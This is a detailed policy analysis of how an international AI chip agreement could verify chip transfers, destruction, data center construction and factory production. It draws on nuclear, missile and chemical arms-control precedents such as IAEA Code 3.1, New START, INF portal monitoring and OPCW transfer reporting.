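The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international." The verification body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. For international shipments, the sender and the recipient must also coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the verification body. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report as soon as it can.

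The nuclear rule also has a two-week period but is much narrower. A state must notify the IAEA two weeks before it prepares nuclear material for export. The agency can then inspect the shipment, but the state does not need its approval. The state reports domestic moves afterwards. Advance notice is required only for exports above one "effective kilogram", which for plutonium is an ordinary kilogram. Smaller shipments to the same country count together if the state expects their total to exceed that amount within three months.

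Read literally, the MIRI draft sets no minimum size for transfers, so a company would need permission to send a single replacement chip. Negotiators could adapt the nuclear rule and require notice only when a recipient would get more than 16 H100-equivalents within three months. The draft uses the same number of chips as its threshold for registering a cluster.

Most transfers would involve new chips. At the recent growth rate, a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would increase by about 750,000 in two weeks, or roughly 300 of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks a day. Each rack may travel from an assembler to a warehouse and then to a data center. If the agreement held the world's stock constant, factories would only replace chips that wore out. If chips last three to six years, factories would ship 50 to 100 racks a day.

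A verification body could handle either volume if companies filed delivery schedules instead of a form for each rack. Large buyers order months ahead, so 14 days' notice need not delay them, but waiting for approval could. Although the draft presumes that the body will approve transfers between members, a slow answer would still leave a company with an empty data hall. A better rule would let a shipment leave if nobody objects within the 14 days.

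Repairs are less predictable. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions in 54 days and faulty chip memory caused another 72. At that rate, about 9% of chips would fail each year, or about 120 a day in a stock of 500,000. Some of the chips in Meta's count probably needed only a reset, so fewer would be replaced.

No operator could wait two weeks for each replacement chip, but operators could keep spares on site, and moving a spare from a shelf to a server in the same building need not count as a transfer. Two weeks' worth of spares would be about 1,700 chips, or 0.3% of the stock, so the rule is workable for large operators. A university with three servers is unlikely to keep a spare, which is another reason to exempt small shipments.

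### Destruction certificates

Under the MIRI draft, broken chips stay on the register until their destruction is certified. This rule has a precedent in New START, which counted missiles toward its limits until their owner converted or eliminated them by agreed procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists how the United States disposed of six Minuteman III missiles in 2024: three in test launches, two by firing their motors on the ground and one by the treaty's elimination procedures.

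This strictness makes sense because a broken chip may be repairable. In a third of the Llama 3 failures above, the memory failed, and the processor beside it may have been fine. A workshop with enough broken chips could build working ones from the parts. The draft therefore bans salvage and resale of components unless the verification body allows it. Chipmakers repair faulty hardware under warranty, so the body would have to permit returns to the factory and track them like other transfers.

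Inspectors would have to record serial numbers before chips are shredded, since nobody can read them afterward. Inspectors can't check a dead chip's identity electronically, so someone could move the label from an expensive chip to a cheaper dead one, have that shredded and keep the expensive chip. To catch this, inspectors would need to open or X-ray a sample of the dead chips.

If chips last three to six years, a state with 500,000 of them would retire about 83,000 to 167,000 a year. Inspectors who came once a month would find 7,000 to 14,000 retired chips waiting. These chips would stay in the book inventory until the inspectors came, so owners would have to store them where they could be counted. If an owner threw away a crate of 500 dead chips, the count would fall 500 short of the book inventory, and the owner would have no way to prove what had happened to them.

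### Early notice of nuclear plants

A state can also report a facility before it holds anything to count. The IAEA requires this for nuclear plants under a rule called Code 3.1. Under the original version, design information was due "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material first arrived. Because a plant can take years to build, the agency might not have heard about one until it was nearly finished.

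In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA's Board changed the rule. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to provide:

- preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first
- further details as the design develops
- a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts
- an updated questionnaire, showing the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives

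Iran's record shows why the timing of notice matters. Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz when an Iranian opposition group exposed the site in 2002. It argued that the original rule did not yet require it to supply the design. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, stopped applying it in 2007 and returned to it under the 2015 nuclear deal.

Iran stopped applying the modified rule again on February 23, 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its director general, calls the rule a legal obligation that still binds Iran. The agency says that it has received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran has publicly announced, and that this significantly obstructs its ability to verify the designs and provide assurance that the program is peaceful. Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a standard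 safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified rule.

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the modified rule, Iran should have given the agency preliminary design information when it decided to build the plant. Declaring it only a day before the first planned visit left no time to arrange another if that one fell through.

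The IAEA's Board voted 23–3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council over its safeguards violations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Security Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the decision. The draft AI agreement has a similar weakness because its Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either could probably block a response to its own failure to report.

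### Which event should trigger notice of a data center

A company's decision to build a data center is the closest equivalent to the trigger in modified Code 3.1. But it happens in private, and a company can easily dispute the date. Negotiators would need an event that leaves a record outside the company:

| Event | What it reveals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Location | The buyer may use a shell company, or never build |
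| Grid application | Location and power | Developers apply in several places, or generate their own power |
| Building permit | Location, size and layout | A converted building may need little new permission |
| Chip order | Type and number of chips | A server maker may place the order without naming a site |

A land purchase is too early and too vague a sign of a planned data center, since most land sales near a power line have nothing to do with AI. A grid application is more useful because it states how many megawatts the developer wants. Many applications never lead to a data center, but a verification body can tolerate false alarms from honest companies. The more serious problem is that a site with its own gas turbines may not need a grid connection, so its developer might never file an application.

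Construction times vary widely. Epoch AI's projections for several of the first gigawatt-scale American sites ranged from about one year to three and a half years. xAI built Colossus 1 much faster by using a former appliance factory in Memphis, and had it running 122 days after starting work. If xAI had been required to give 180 days' notice before the first chips arrived, it would have had to file about two months before work began. For a project this fast, the original Code 3.1 deadline would have come earlier than one based on the start of construction.

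The best rule would therefore combine early notice with a minimum waiting period. An owner could file when it decided to build, and no later than when it first applied for power or a permit. It would file again at least 180 days before the first chips arrived. Companies racing to open data centers would object strongly to the second deadline, and 90 days might be a reasonable compromise if inspectors could work that quickly.

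The verification body could enforce the rule through chip deliveries. Under the MIRI draft, it tracks new chips until they are installed in a declared cluster, so it could refuse to approve a delivery to a site whose owner had not reported it. Ordering through a server maker would be less of a loophole, because the delivery notice would still have to name a destination. This check would work only for chips that the body was already tracking. It would miss a hidden site filled with old, undeclared chips, but satellite images might reveal the site during construction, and the failure to report it would then be a violation in itself.

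Conversions need their own reporting trigger, since an owner can fill an ordinary data center or a cryptocurrency mine with AI chips without buying land or applying for more power. Draft nuclear regulations from the UK government (2026) address a similar problem by requiring operators to report design changes that alter a plant's purpose, type or capacity. The operator must report them as soon as it decides on them, again at least 200 days before work starts, and once more when the facility is complete.

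Early notice of construction makes sense only for large sites. A cluster just above 16 H100-equivalents fits in an ordinary room and needs no construction, so transfer notices would have to cover it. For larger sites, competitors could learn where a company intended to expand from a plan filed years ahead. The standard safeguards agreement limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. It also lets a state show especially sensitive designs to inspectors on its own premises instead of handing over copies. Data center owners could do the same with floor plans and network layouts, but still file the location and planned power capacity.

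### When a state stops reporting

Russia had refused American inspections since 2022, and in February 2023 it announced that it was suspending New START. On February 28 it stopped sending the notices that the two countries had exchanged for twelve years. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data update in March and its notices from June 1.

The loss made small violations harder to detect, more so than large ones. For 2024, the US State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But it thought Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites and other intelligence could not replace the warhead counts that Russia had declared for each base, or the inspections that checked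 them.

Chip declarations would go out of date much faster than missile declarations. By the end of 2024, Russia had sent no notices under the New START treaty for 22 months, but the old figures were still a useful guide because missile forces change slowly. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would increase almost sixfold in 22 months, so a list that old would cover only about a sixth of it.

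New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty now limits the US and Russian nuclear arsenals. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

An AI agreement could give states a stronger reason to keep reporting. If the verification body had to approve every large transfer, it could hold up chip deliveries to a state that missed a filing. Most countries import their AI chips, so a delay would affect them within weeks. The threat would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips. A state that had already stockpiled enough chips for a forbidden training run could ignore it.

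## Declaring chip factories, memory and advanced packaging

A verification body can delay a chip delivery only if it knows the chips exist. Declarations by factories would show how many AI chips the world has made without relying on the companies that own them. That total is needed to calculate how many chips are unaccounted for, and public estimates of the total are too rough for that calculation.

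Comparing factory figures with owners' declarations works best when different governments are responsible for each. TSMC makes the processors for most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea, so the United States could not easily adjust the factory figures to match a false list of data centers. China could adjust the figures for chips that Chinese companies both make and use.

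### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, typically 300 mm across, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints many copies of the processor, called dies, on each wafer. Memory companies separately make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor. A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base that connects them. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. After testing, another company usually builds the finished chips into servers.

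Each step produces something that a company can count:

| Step | What the company could declare |
|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Monthly capacity; wafers started and finished for each design; good dies; scrap; customer |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks made, by generation and size; scrap; buyer |
| Advanced packaging | Dies and stacks received; packages started, finished and ruined; customer |
| Testing | Chips passed, by model and serial number; rejects |
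| Server assembly | Chips received; servers built; chips returned; destination |

Market analysts already track some of these figures. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) covers each memory maker's output and capacity, the generations of memory and the number of layers in a stack.

The declarations would also need to cover stock at every step of production. Nvidia's inventory, including unfinished chips and raw materials, was worth $21.4 billion in January 2026. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that the company had about 700,000 finished H200 chips, each as fast as an H100, in stock at the end of 2025. None of these chips would have appeared in a data center's declaration.

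Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished. If production is growing, comparing the wafers finished in a quarter with the chips sold in that quarter would make it look as though chips had gone missing. Companies could avoid this by giving each batch a number that stays with it from the fab to the server.

### The yield calculation

The number of usable dies depends on three figures:

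good dies = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. An H100 die has an area of 814 mm², and a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 of them after losses at the round edge. Ten thousand wafers therefore hold about 600,000 dies, of which 480,000 work at a yield of 80% and 510,000 at 85%. A fab that declared a yield of 80% when the true figure was 85% could hide 30,000 working dies. If these were made into H100s and run at half their rated speed, they would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about 19 hours.

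A disagreement of five percentage points is quite possible, because the yield of large dies is very sensitive to small changes in manufacturing quality. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the share of defect-free dies is e^(−area × defects per unit of area). With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 44% of H100-sized dies are defect-free, compared with 38% at 0.12. For a phone chip of 100 mm², the same change lowers the share from 90% to 89%.

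Many imperfect dies are still usable. An H100 needs only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die, so Nvidia can switch off faulty ones. Yield therefore depends partly on what the company is willing to sell. Even at an 85% yield, 10,000 wafers leave 90,000 rejected dies, and some of these might work in a slower chip. Scher and colleagues would keep broken chips on the register, but their draft should also specify whether that includes dies that failed before packaging.

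The number of wafers is also uncertain. TSMC publishes its revenue from each generation of manufacturing technology, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer. For TSMC's 3 nm technology in the last quarter of 2025, a price of $20,000 gives 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI considers prices from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible, which gives a range of 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. A declaration would replace this estimate with a number from TSMC's production records.

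### Narrowing the count with memory and packaging

Suppose inspectors know that a fab finished 10,000 H100 wafers but cannot tell whether the yield was 80% or 85%. An 80 GB H100 needs five memory stacks, and memory makers report delivering 2.45 million, enough for 490,000 chips. About 30 H100s fit on a packaging wafer, and the packaging plant reports using 16,300 packaging wafers, enough for 489,000 packages. It ruined 9,000 packages and finished 480,000. Server assemblers report building 60,000 eight-chip servers, which also hold 480,000 chips in total.

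These figures rule out a yield of 80%, because the plant could not have packaged 489,000 good dies if the fab had made only 480,000. The yield was at least 81.5%. If it was 85%, 21,000 good dies are left over, but they are not working chips without memory and packaging. The dispute is now only about these leftover dies, which inspectors can ask to see.

Memory and packaging are also better measures of total AI chip production than logic wafers, because AI chips use most of the world's supply of both. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. The rest of the wafers went mainly into phones, computers and other products. If fabs secretly moved 1% of the world's advanced wafers (about 33,000) from phone chips to AI chips, they could make about 2 million candidate dies the size of an H100.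 One percent of CoWoS capacity, or about 6,000 packaging wafers, is enough for only 180,000 H100s.

### How few companies are involved

TSMC dominates the production of advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips are made with versions of its 5 nm technology, which probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on these chips, so its sales records would help show who can build a competing plant.

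Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Counterpoint Research (2026), SK Hynix's share of the market fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Micron had 18% in the second quarter of 2026. Inspectors who focused on SK Hynix would have missed a growing share of production.

Advanced packaging is becoming less concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC has no rival of comparable scale or yield. But outside packaging companies could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). That would give these companies about 30% of the total, so declarations from TSMC alone would no longer be enough.

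TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and outside estimates vary widely. In 2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

### China's domestic production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia, but still more than the largest data center in the world held in May 2026. Other Chinese companies add to the total, including Cambricon, which is aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

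The memory check described above works poorly for these chips. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production by the type of memory:

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

An accurate declaration of China's own HBM production would account for only 16% of Huawei's chips. Half use no HBM, and another third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. A teardown of the 910C also found processor dies made by TSMC. A baseline declaration would therefore have to list loose dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, which would make later counts easier.

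Estimates of China's logic capacity differ by a factor of about two. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a national target of 100,000 a month, a fivefold increase over two years, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also reports that Huawei is getting two dedicated fabs, though it is unclear who owns them. A declaration would have to name the operator of each fab, because a list of SMIC's plants might leave these two out.

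SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, according to SemiAnalysis. HBM is the tighter limit for now, but that may change. HBM stacks use DRAM, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, increased its share of the world DRAM market from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research.

China's Ascend processors take about eight months to make, from the start of a wafer to the packaged chip, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. At 1.5 million chips a year, around a million could be unfinished at any moment, and a baseline that counted only finished chips would miss them.

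### What Article VI would require

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers chip production. The verification body would coordinate monitoring of the factories so that new chips are tracked until they are installed. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic and memory and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. An annex that has not yet been written would set out the methods.

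The article does not explicitly require states to file production figures, but inspectors would need them. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections to check, among other things, that a fab has the capacity it claims, which assumes that the capacity has already been reported. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, three include fab inspections and two would allow limits on production.

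Where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place, Article VI would halt AI chip production until the verification body approved the tracking arrangements. The article sets no transition period, so on a literal reading every AI chip factory would stop on the first day. A factory could keep making phone chips, but inspectors would need to know which designs it was printing. A halt would be easier to enforce at advanced packaging plants, which mostly serve AI chips. If a factory closed for good, monitoring would end only after the body had overseen the closure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a factory has shut down.

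The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also limit total yearly production. The limit is meant to let owners replace old chips and expand modestly, while preventing any state from building up a surplus to use after leaving the agreement. If the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents last three to six years, replacing them would take 3.4 to 6.7 million a year. That is 15% to 29% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026, so chipmakers would strongly oppose such a limit.

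The limit would have to be set in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 2026 chips average almost four H100-equivalents each, so replacing old H100s one for one would nearly quadruple computing capacity.

Article VI is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips. The verification body would normally approve chip sales between members, but equipment sales would need the Executive Council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, while a state that built up its own factories could leave the agreement and keep producing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today because of the size and complexity required. They expect such fabs to become more feasible if dangerous training comes to need fewer or simpler chips.

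### Monitoring missile plants

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as a precedent for monitoring factories. The treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants for as long as 13 years. The first teams arrived on July 2, 1988, about a month after the treaty took effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Both teams watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but could not go inside the plants.

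Votkinsk posed a problem similar to that of a fab that makes both AI and phone chips. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and their canisters were similar in size and weight. One difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 on the SS-25. Before any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile reached the gate, the Soviets had to declare it. Inspectors could weigh and measure the railcar and take an image of the missile inside. Up to eight times a year, they could have a canister opened.

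Within three days of the end of each month, the inspectors reported how many declared missile shipments had left, according to the inspection protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors at a chip packaging plant could make the same kind of monthly count.

Chips are much easier to carry out of a factory unnoticed than missiles. Under the INF protocol, inspectors had to let a vehicle pass if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile. That rule would not work at a fab, because a standard carrier of 25 wafers holds about 1,500 candidate H100 dies. Inspectors would need cameras and production records inside the plant. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect, and new chip plants could similarly be designed to send all finished packages through one counting point.

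The treaty also provided that, after the second year, both sides would lose their inspection rights if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones. If assembly resumed, so would the inspections. A chip agreement could use the same rule for a fab that stopped making AI chips, but the pause would have to be long enough to cover China's eight-month production cycle.

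### Phone chips and gaming processors

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips made on the same lines, because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Huawei's 950PR shows that large amounts of HBM are already an unreliable sign. Inspectors would do better to check the chip's design. A fab needs a separate set of masks for each design, which are the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. A declaration could list the mask sets in use and the number of wafers printed with each.

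Gaming processors use ordinary graphics memory and don't need advanced packaging, so neither of those counts would include them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming processor from 2022, has about a sixth of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 96 of them would reach the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that owners can "effectively" repurpose for AI. But Article VI doesn't restrict sales of "non-AI" advanced chips between members, and the draft doesn't specify which category gaming processors belong to.

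Registering every gaming card would be out of proportion to the danger. Manufacturers could instead declare how many of each model they made and report unusually large orders. A verification body would then at least know whether a country had bought 50,000 cards or 5 million.

### Trade secrets

A fab's yield helps determine its costs, and competitors would like to know it. Epoch AI has to estimate yields because neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose them. Anyone who knew how many wafers a fab finished and how many good dies they produced could easily calculate the yield. Customer names and order sizes are also sensitive, because they can reveal a product months before its launch.

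The verification body could publish only the world total of finished chips and keep the figures for each plant confidential. For the most sensitive records, inspectors could read the wafer logs at the fab and take away only the number of good dies. This would keep the yield secret from other governments, but those governments would have to trust the inspectors' count. TSMC would probably also insist that inspectors be barred from later working for a competitor such as Samsung, which makes both memory and logic chips.

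### Taiwan's legal status

Most of the world's advanced logic chips are made in Taiwan, which cannot formally join an agreement of this kind because of its political status. The White House told Congress in 2014 that this status prevents Taiwan from joining multilateral nonproliferation treaties. Under Article VI, the verification body would normally refuse transfers of AI chips and manufacturing equipment to places outside the agreement. Unless the agreement made special provision for Taiwan, TSMC could lose access to new manufacturing equipment.

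Nuclear safeguards offer a way around this. The Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, before the People's Republic took over China's seat at the UN. Taiwan says it abides by the treaty, and the United States regards Taiwan as bound by it. Under a December 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States, which is still in force, the IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission says in *IAEA* that Taiwan also accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol in 1998, through an exchange of letters with the agency, and that the cooperation includes unannounced inspections.

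Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan could declare that it considered itself bound by the agreement and open its fabs to inspectors. Because the United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, they are represented by the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington. These two offices could sign the papers, as they did for a later nuclear cooperation agreement.

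The nuclear precedent is helpful but limited. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention and has no equivalent arrangement for chemical weapons. The Nautilus Institute has called Taiwan a legal and political "black hole" in nonproliferation because it is shut out of treaties and export control groups. Beijing had no vote on the nuclear agreement, which was made before the People's Republic joined the IAEA in 1984, but it would have a veto on the Executive Council under the AI draft.

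Taiwan would be reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories, but inspectors from third countries could ease that problem. China might object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. Negotiators could borrow the wording of the IAEA, which refers to the island as "Taiwan, China" and reports on its safeguards there separately from those in the People's Republic.

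## Comparing exporters' and importers' reports

An AI chip may cross several borders between the packaging plant and its data center, and each crossing involves two governments that can report it. Under mirror reporting, the exporting and importing states each report the transfer, and a verification body compares the two reports. If Taiwan reports sending 10,000 chips to Malaysia and Malaysia reports receiving 9,000, someone has to explain the other 1,000. Malaysia could hide them only if Taiwan also underreported the shipment.

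For decades, states have compared exporters' and importers' reports on weapons, chemicals and nuclear material. The two reports often do not match, and many of the known causes are clerical.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after the Gulf War, mainly because of concern about the Middle East. It asks every state to report its yearly exports and imports of battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, large-caliber artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Reporting is voluntary and began in 1993.

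*Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019) shows that participation peaked at 124 states for 2001 and fell to 48, a quarter of the UN's members, for 2017. It has since recovered only partly. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, received 65 reports in 2024, down from 74 the year before. Nine of the ten largest arms exporters reported for 2017, but only three of the ten largest importers did.

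Even when the exporter and importer both report, their entries seldom match. For 2017, exporters filed 81 relevant entries about countries that had also sent in a report, and only 20 matched an entry from the importer, even though Wezeman accepted numbers that differed by up to 25%. SIPRI (2015), the Stockholm research institute where Wezeman works, had earlier checked 50 transfers between countries that had both reported. The two sides agreed exactly on 5 and gave different numbers for 6. The other 39 appeared in only one country's report.

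Some of these mismatches arise because countries define a transfer differently. The United States leaves out weapons it leases or lends, but the recipients often report them as imports. India leaves out Russian-designed tanks and aircraft that it assembles from kits. Britain reported exporting eight Typhoon fighters to Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer reported delivering eleven. The figures differ because the government reports a yearly average based on export licenses.

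One country's report sometimes includes what the other's leaves out. Australia declined to say how many items it imported from the United States in the missile category in 2017, but the American report gave the number as four.

Mandatory reporting increases participation. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report almost the same data as the Register, and 61% of those obliged to report for 2017 had done so by March 2019. An AI agreement that made reporting mandatory would probably get a higher response rate than the Register, but it would still need a penalty for states that don't file.

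### Chemical transfers

Each year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they traded with each country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) records a discrepancy when the exporter's and importer's figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

States declared 807 transfers above the thresholds for 2023, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies (OPCW, 2025). The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives nearly the same rate for 2019, 581 out of 817.

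The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains how honest reports come to differ:

- **Errors:** One official writes "1,500 tonnes" to mean fifteen hundred, and another reads it as one and a half.
- **Dates:** A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, which creates a discrepancy in both years.
- **Thresholds:** Some countries collect reports only from companies whose own trade is above the threshold, so small traders drop out of the total. In one example, the exporter declares 1.2 tonnes and the importer 2.6.
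- **Definitions:** An exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, and the importer declares its two ingredients as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The weights agree, but the OPCW's system records three discrepancies.
- **Re-export:** The exporter names a country that the chemical only passed through.
- **Free ports:** Goods enter a free-trade zone without the government's knowledge, so it declares nothing.

The OPCW has tried several remedies. According to the WTO, OPCW members agreed in 2008 to define an import, for these declarations, as the physical movement of chemicals into a state's territory or control from another state's. On the reply form, a state chooses the cause of a discrepancy from a menu, and for some causes the corrected figure automatically amends its declaration. These measures had not noticeably reduced the rate of new discrepancies by the 2023 declarations, although states may have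 resolved many of them afterwards. National officials also discussed the problem, and the role of customs, at a meeting in November 2024.

Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, have a much better record. Both sides reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. The convention requires both states to give notice 30 days before each shipment, so officials compare individual shipments instead of yearly totals. Twenty-nine transfers are also far easier to track than 1,600. Still, the Schedule 1 record is a good argument for basing chip reports on individual shipments, which the advance notices in the MIRI draft would allow.

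Frequent unintentional discrepancies also make cheating harder to find. If ten of the 567 mismatches in 2023 had been deliberate, an investigator who picked one at random would have had less than a 2% chance of choosing a deliberate one.

### Nuclear transfers and the Voluntary Reporting Scheme

The IAEA compares reports on a much larger scale. It receives about 500,000 reports of nuclear transfers a year, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). Its software matches about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of foreign ones. Staff have to examine the rest, and some cases have stayed open for decades.

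Matching the reports is difficult partly because the two sides describe the same shipment differently. The receiver may weigh the material again or give the batch a new name. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that the receiver first report the sender's figures and batch name, then file any correction separately. One shipment can also correspond to several receipts, or several shipments to one receipt, as Cain, Kovacic and colleagues (2018) note in *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification*, so matching software has to allow for both.

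If an importer copies the exporter's figures without opening the container, the two reports will match even when half the contents are missing. Importers should therefore scan the serial numbers on the hardware and not simply confirm the exporter's list.

The IAEA also has a Voluntary Reporting Scheme for trade that states are not obliged to report. It dates from the early 1990s, when the agency wanted both importers and exporters to report their trade in nuclear material and equipment. In June 1993 a British minister told Parliament that his department would report quarterly on licensed equipment exports to countries outside the European Community (Hansard, 1993).

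According to Krawec, the scheme can include uranium ore concentrates, shipping routes and transfers below the mandatory thresholds. Those thresholds can be large. Under its agreement with the IAEA, published by the UK government (2024), Britain must report exports of uranium that has not yet reached the stage of full safeguards only if those to a country without nuclear weapons exceed ten tonnes in a year, though it could report smaller amounts voluntarily.

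Krawec's AI version of the scheme would have developers publish more about their models. A version for chips would be closer to the original. If states had to report only transfers of more than 16 H100-equivalents, exporters could voluntarily report smaller ones, and the verification body might notice one buyer ordering eight chips at a time through ten countries. But voluntary reports are unreliable for matching exporters' records with importers'. Gilligan and colleagues found that some nuclear transfers stay unmatched because the sender chose to report them and the receiver did not. The verification body should therefore use voluntary reports as leads and not treat a missing report from the importer as a discrepancy.

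### How truthful reports can disagree

Suppose country A makes 10,000 chips and ships them to country B in March. Companies in B build them into servers, keep 2,000 chips and send 8,000 on to country C in late December. The servers arrive in January. A knew where the chips were going, so it reports exports by final destination. B and C report physical movements. Their reports for the year look like this:

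| Route | Exporter reports | Importer reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| A to C | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| B to C | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 18,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The exporter's and importer's figures don't match on any of the three routes, even though nobody has lied. Total reported exports are also 8,000 higher than the number of chips that exist, because both A and B reported the re-exported chips.

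When C reports its 8,000 imports the next year, the two-year totals will agree at 18,000, but the entries for A to B and A to C will still be wrong. If A had also reported physical movements, the entries for A to B would match at 10,000 and the entry for A to C would disappear. Only the 8,000 chips in transit would still need explaining, and a shipment number on both B's and C's reports would resolve that in January.

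### Reporting rules for chips

A chip agreement should therefore count every physical border crossing as a transfer, including leases, loans and repairs. Both sides should use the exporter's shipment number and dispatch date. If a ship turns back with engine trouble, the exporter should cancel the shipment number so that nobody waits for a receipt. Gilligan and colleagues included this case in an exercise for officials.

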